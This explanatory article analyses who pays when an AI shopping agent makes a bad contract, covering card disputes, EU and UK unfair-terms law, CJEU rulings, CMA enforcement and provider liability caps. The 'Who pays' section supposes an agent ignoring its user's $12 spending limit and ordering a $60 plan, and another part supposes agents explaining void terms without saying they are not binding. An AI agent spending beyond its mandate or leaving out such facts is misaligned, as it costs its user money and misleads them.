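A card dispute works best when a stranger used the card. US federal law doesn't treat a credit card charge as unauthorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, and a user who gives an agent a card has given it something close to that authority. Several large banks, including Bank of America and Capital One, warn that consumers may have to pay when an agent they authorised misunderstands them, according to KSL's *Your AI can shop for you*.

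In the EU and UK, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. Someone who approved a $60 order with a fingerprint consented to that payment. If they had only given the agent standing permission to spend up to $12, they could argue that the $60 payment exceeded their consent, but the payment rules don't mention AI agents.

The eight-week rule is more useful against the storage plan's change clause. It applies to payments the seller collects, if the authorisation didn't fix the amount and the charge is higher than the customer could reasonably have expected. A renewal at $15 a month after a year at $10 might qualify.

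UK credit card users can also claim against the card company under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, which makes it liable along with the seller for misrepresentation or breach of contract on items that cost more than £100 and up to £30,000. A digital wallet that comes between the card company and the seller can break the link that section 75 requires, so an agent's choice of payment method may affect its user's rights.

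Getting a payment reversed doesn't end the contract. The agent should send the seller a cancellation notice as well, or the user may still owe the money.

### What happens to an unfair term

Under Article 6(1) of the 1993 directive, an unfair term doesn't bind the consumer, and the rest of the contract stays in force if it can exist without the term. Sections 62 and 67 of the UK Act have the same effect. If the storage company's change clause is unfair, the price stays at $10 a month, and a customer who paid $15 a month for four months should get $20 back. If the renewal clause is unfair, the plan ends after a year, and if the arbitration clause is unfair, the customer can go to court.

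In *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), the CJEU ruled that national judges may not reduce an unfair term to an acceptable version, because sellers would then risk little by starting with an extreme one. A judge who found a 60-day cancellation deadline unfair therefore couldn't change it to 30 days. However, the CJEU held in *Kásler* (2014) that a judge may replace the term with a rule from national law if removing it would void the whole contract and hurt the consumer, for example by making a loan repayable at once. American judges have more freedom to limit a clause and enforce what remains.

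Consumers can also reclaim what they paid under the term. Spain's Supreme Court had limited refunds of certain mortgage interest to amounts paid from May 2013, but the CJEU rejected that cut-off in *Gutiérrez Naranjo* (2016). National law may set a deadline for refund claims, but under *BNP Paribas Personal Finance* (2021) the deadline can't pass before consumers could know about their rights.

The CJEU held in *Pannon* (2009) that a national court must examine whether a term is unfair, even if the consumer never raises the issue, once the court has the necessary facts and law. The consumer may still choose to keep the term. Section 71 of the UK Act imposes a similar duty. American courts have no general equivalent, so the consumer normally has to argue that a term is unconscionable.

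### Why void terms still cost consumers money

A judge can raise unfairness only in a case that reaches court, and few people sue over $120. If a storage company charges 1,000 customers $120 each under a void renewal clause and refunds the 50 who complain, it keeps $114,000 of the $120,000 it collected.

Many customers believe the contract, so they don't complain. In experiments with tenants, the law professor Meirav Furth-Matzkin found that people who had read an unenforceable clause in a lease were more likely to give up rights they had. A void clause can also work as a threat, like the financial adviser's £800 fee for handling a complaint.

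Agents could make this worse if, as Arbel and Becher warn, they explain void terms without telling the user they aren't binding. But an agent that recognises the renewal clause as probably void can draft a complaint in seconds. If 800 of the 1,000 customers complained and got a refund, the company would keep only $24,000 and have much less reason to use the clause.

### Who pays in three cases

If an agent with a limit of $12 a month orders a one-year plan at $60 a month, the contract normally binds the user, who will pay $576 more than the limit over the year. An EU or UK customer who notices after ten days can cancel and pay about $20 at most. Once the cancellation period ends, the user's best claim is usually against the agent's provider. That claim is strong if the provider advertised spending limits and the agent ignored one, since a program can easily enforce such a limit. It is much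 weaker if the user asked only for "plenty of storage".

If the agent missed an unfair clause, the seller should bear most of the loss in the EU and UK, because the clause doesn't bind the user. An American user whose agent missed an arbitration clause will usually have to arbitrate. The agent's provider may also owe the user something, depending on what it promised and how carefully it built the agent. Good detectors still miss about one unfair clause in ten, so a single miss is weak evidence that the provider was careless. A provider whose agent never opened the terms would be easier to call careless. The user is worst off if the agent bargained over the clause and so took it outside the 1993 directive. The seller might then keep the money, leaving the user with only a claim against the provider.

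A seller should bear the loss if it misled the agent, for example with a "cancel any time" summary that left out the 60-day deadline. Contract law generally lets someone who relied on a false statement cancel the contract or claim damages. UK consumers can also unwind many contracts within 90 days after a misleading action by the seller. English criminal law already rejects an argument similar to one the seller might make, that it deceived only a machine. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a false statement submitted to a machine can count as a representation. The user still has to prove what the agent saw, so the saved copy of the terms is important evidence.

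The seller also cannot blame its own AI. The CMA's March 2026 guidance tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplied it. The law firm TLT's *Agentic AI* advises businesses to get warranties from their suppliers, which may let a shop recover its loss from the developer after compensating the customer.

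The guidance is mainly about sellers' agents, such as those that process refunds, answer customers' questions and run marketing campaigns. The closest example to a consumer's agent is a service that looks for the cheapest deals, which must disclose how much of the market it searched and any links with suppliers. The guidance also applies to the provider of a personal agent, because it is a business with its own customers. The guidance doesn't cover who pays when that agent follows the law but makes a bad contract with somebody else.

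### The provider's terms and the gaps in the law

Providers can use their terms to shift losses back to users. After Meta bought Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, it made users solely responsible for their agents' actions and omissions, according to AINews' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*. Veri's *Terms of Service*, for an unrelated online service, cap its total liability at $100, exclude indirect damages and send most disputes to individual arbitration. Under such a cap, the user with the $60 storage plan could recover at most $100 of the $576. The provider might also call the whole amount an indirect loss and refuse to pay anything.

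Such clauses must pass the same fairness tests as a storage company's. The Annex to the 1993 directive lists terms that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when the business fails to perform. A UK business that provides a paid service can't exclude its duty to use reasonable care and skill. Protection is less certain when the agent is free to use, because some UK rights apply only if the customer has paid. EU law on digital services also covers many services that people receive in exchange for personal data.

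The CMA wants providers' terms to contain no surprises about who is responsible if something goes wrong. Meta changed Muse's UK terms after the CMA contacted the company. The CMA considers the new version fairer but hasn't cleared it, and will keep reviewing how Muse works in practice. In the US, courts often enforce liability caps, so the provider's terms may decide the case.

Legislators have done little to fill the gaps. The EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, as AIhub notes. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive could compensate someone if a defective program destroyed their photos, but not for a purely financial loss such as an unwanted subscription. A policy brief from the ACM, an association of computing professionals, found no case law establishing whether the model's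 provider, the company that deployed the agent or the user is responsible for harm, according to Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns*.

The think tank interface proposes making developers responsible once an agent is so autonomous that its user has little control. It compares this with the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability away from the person in the car at certain levels of automation. The comparison fits a breached spending limit well but a disputed renewal clause less well, because the user may have wanted automatic renewal and only the mandate can show whether they did.

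Payments could become an exception. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has warned technology companies to check whether their agents provide regulated services, including payment services, according to The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026). If an agent does, its user may be able to complain to the Financial Ombudsman for free. For other disputes, Osborne Clarke's *Consumer law* (2026) reported in March that a new UK regime for resolving disputes outside court had started. UK regulators also have an online form for reporting problems with AI agents. The reports help regulators spot patterns, but users should still complain to the company to get their own money back.

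### Fines and refunds

The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, which would be £100 million for a company with a turnover of £1 billion. Its actual fines have been much smaller. Cochrane, who heads the CMA's consumer protection work, reports just over £11.8 million in fines and £2.3 million in redress between April and mid-October 2026. The CMA had opened 20 investigations since its new powers began 18 months earlier.

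Most of the settled cases were about how companies presented prices. *StubHub stung for nearly £900k as the CMA cracks down* (Young, 2026) reports that the CMA fined the ticket seller nearly £900,000 for hiding mandatory fees and ordered refunds for more than 50,000 customers. Marks Electrical's *Conclusion of CMA Investigation* gives a penalty of £0.7 million, reduced from £1.2 million because the company settled, and about £0.6 million for customers. That case concerned optional services at the checkout, a kind of design that can also mislead an agent. Neither case shows how the CMA would punish an unfair contract term. Its open investigation into how Microsoft told customers about changes to their Microsoft 365 subscriptions is closer to the storage plan's change clause.

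In the EU, national authorities enforce consumer law, and the Commission only coordinates them. The proposals of November 2026 would let the Commission investigate large cross-border cases itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. But the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains that the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly, which is why the Commission proposed a regulation instead of another directive. The 1993 rules on unfair terms would remain a directive. The Commission could therefore probably fine a storage company that used a banned design to get customers to accept a renewal, but not one whose renewal clause was merely unfair.

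American penalties can be far larger. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, to settle the FTC's claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. The FTC relied on the federal law on automatic renewals, so it did not have to show that a term was unconscionable.

### Challenging a clause for every customer

A consumer organisation can challenge a clause before it harms anyone. Article 7 of the 1993 directive requires EU countries to let such organisations, or other bodies with a legitimate interest, contest standard terms in court or before an authority. In the UK, the CMA and the consumer group Which? are among the bodies that can seek an injunction. The CJEU accepted in *Invitel* (2012) that a successful challenge can protect every customer with the same terms, even those who took no part in the case.

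Clause detectors such as CLAUDETTE are better suited to regulators than to individual buyers. Poland's consumer authority has built its own AI system, ARBUZ, to search standard contracts for prohibited clauses. In a contract of 150 clauses, BERT would raise about 29 flags. If a lawyer spent two minutes on each, checking them would take about an hour. That is a lot for somebody buying photo storage, but very little for a regulator whose decision will protect a million customers. At the same speed, one lawyer could check the flags from 1,000 companies in about six months.

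Legal action against unfair terms is much slower than detecting them. Tsai and colleagues found unfavourable financial terms on about 3,500 popular shopping sites. Even if only a tenth of those sites broke the law, there would be 350 cases, compared with the CMA's 20 investigations of all kinds in 18 months. Regulators can reach more companies by writing to a whole industry, as the CMA did with heating oil suppliers about the fairness of their terms. A detector could then check which companies had changed their contracts.

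An agent that resists a clause on its own protects its user without waiting for a court case, and it can also refuse terms that are lawful but unwanted. But the clause stays in place for everyone else, and a seller that recognises agents may offer them a better contract than it offers people. Collective action is therefore the better main defence against terms that break the law. It is harder in the US, where arbitration clauses often rule out class actions, though they don't stop the FTC or a state attorney general from suing.

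Agents could also help the organisations that bring these cases. With the user's permission, an agent could send a consumer group the suspect clause, the seller's name and the date, leaving out the user's details. The group would soon see which clauses affected the most people and which companies had reintroduced old ones. The group would still need a lawyer to read each clause before acting, because reports from the same model may all repeat one mistake.
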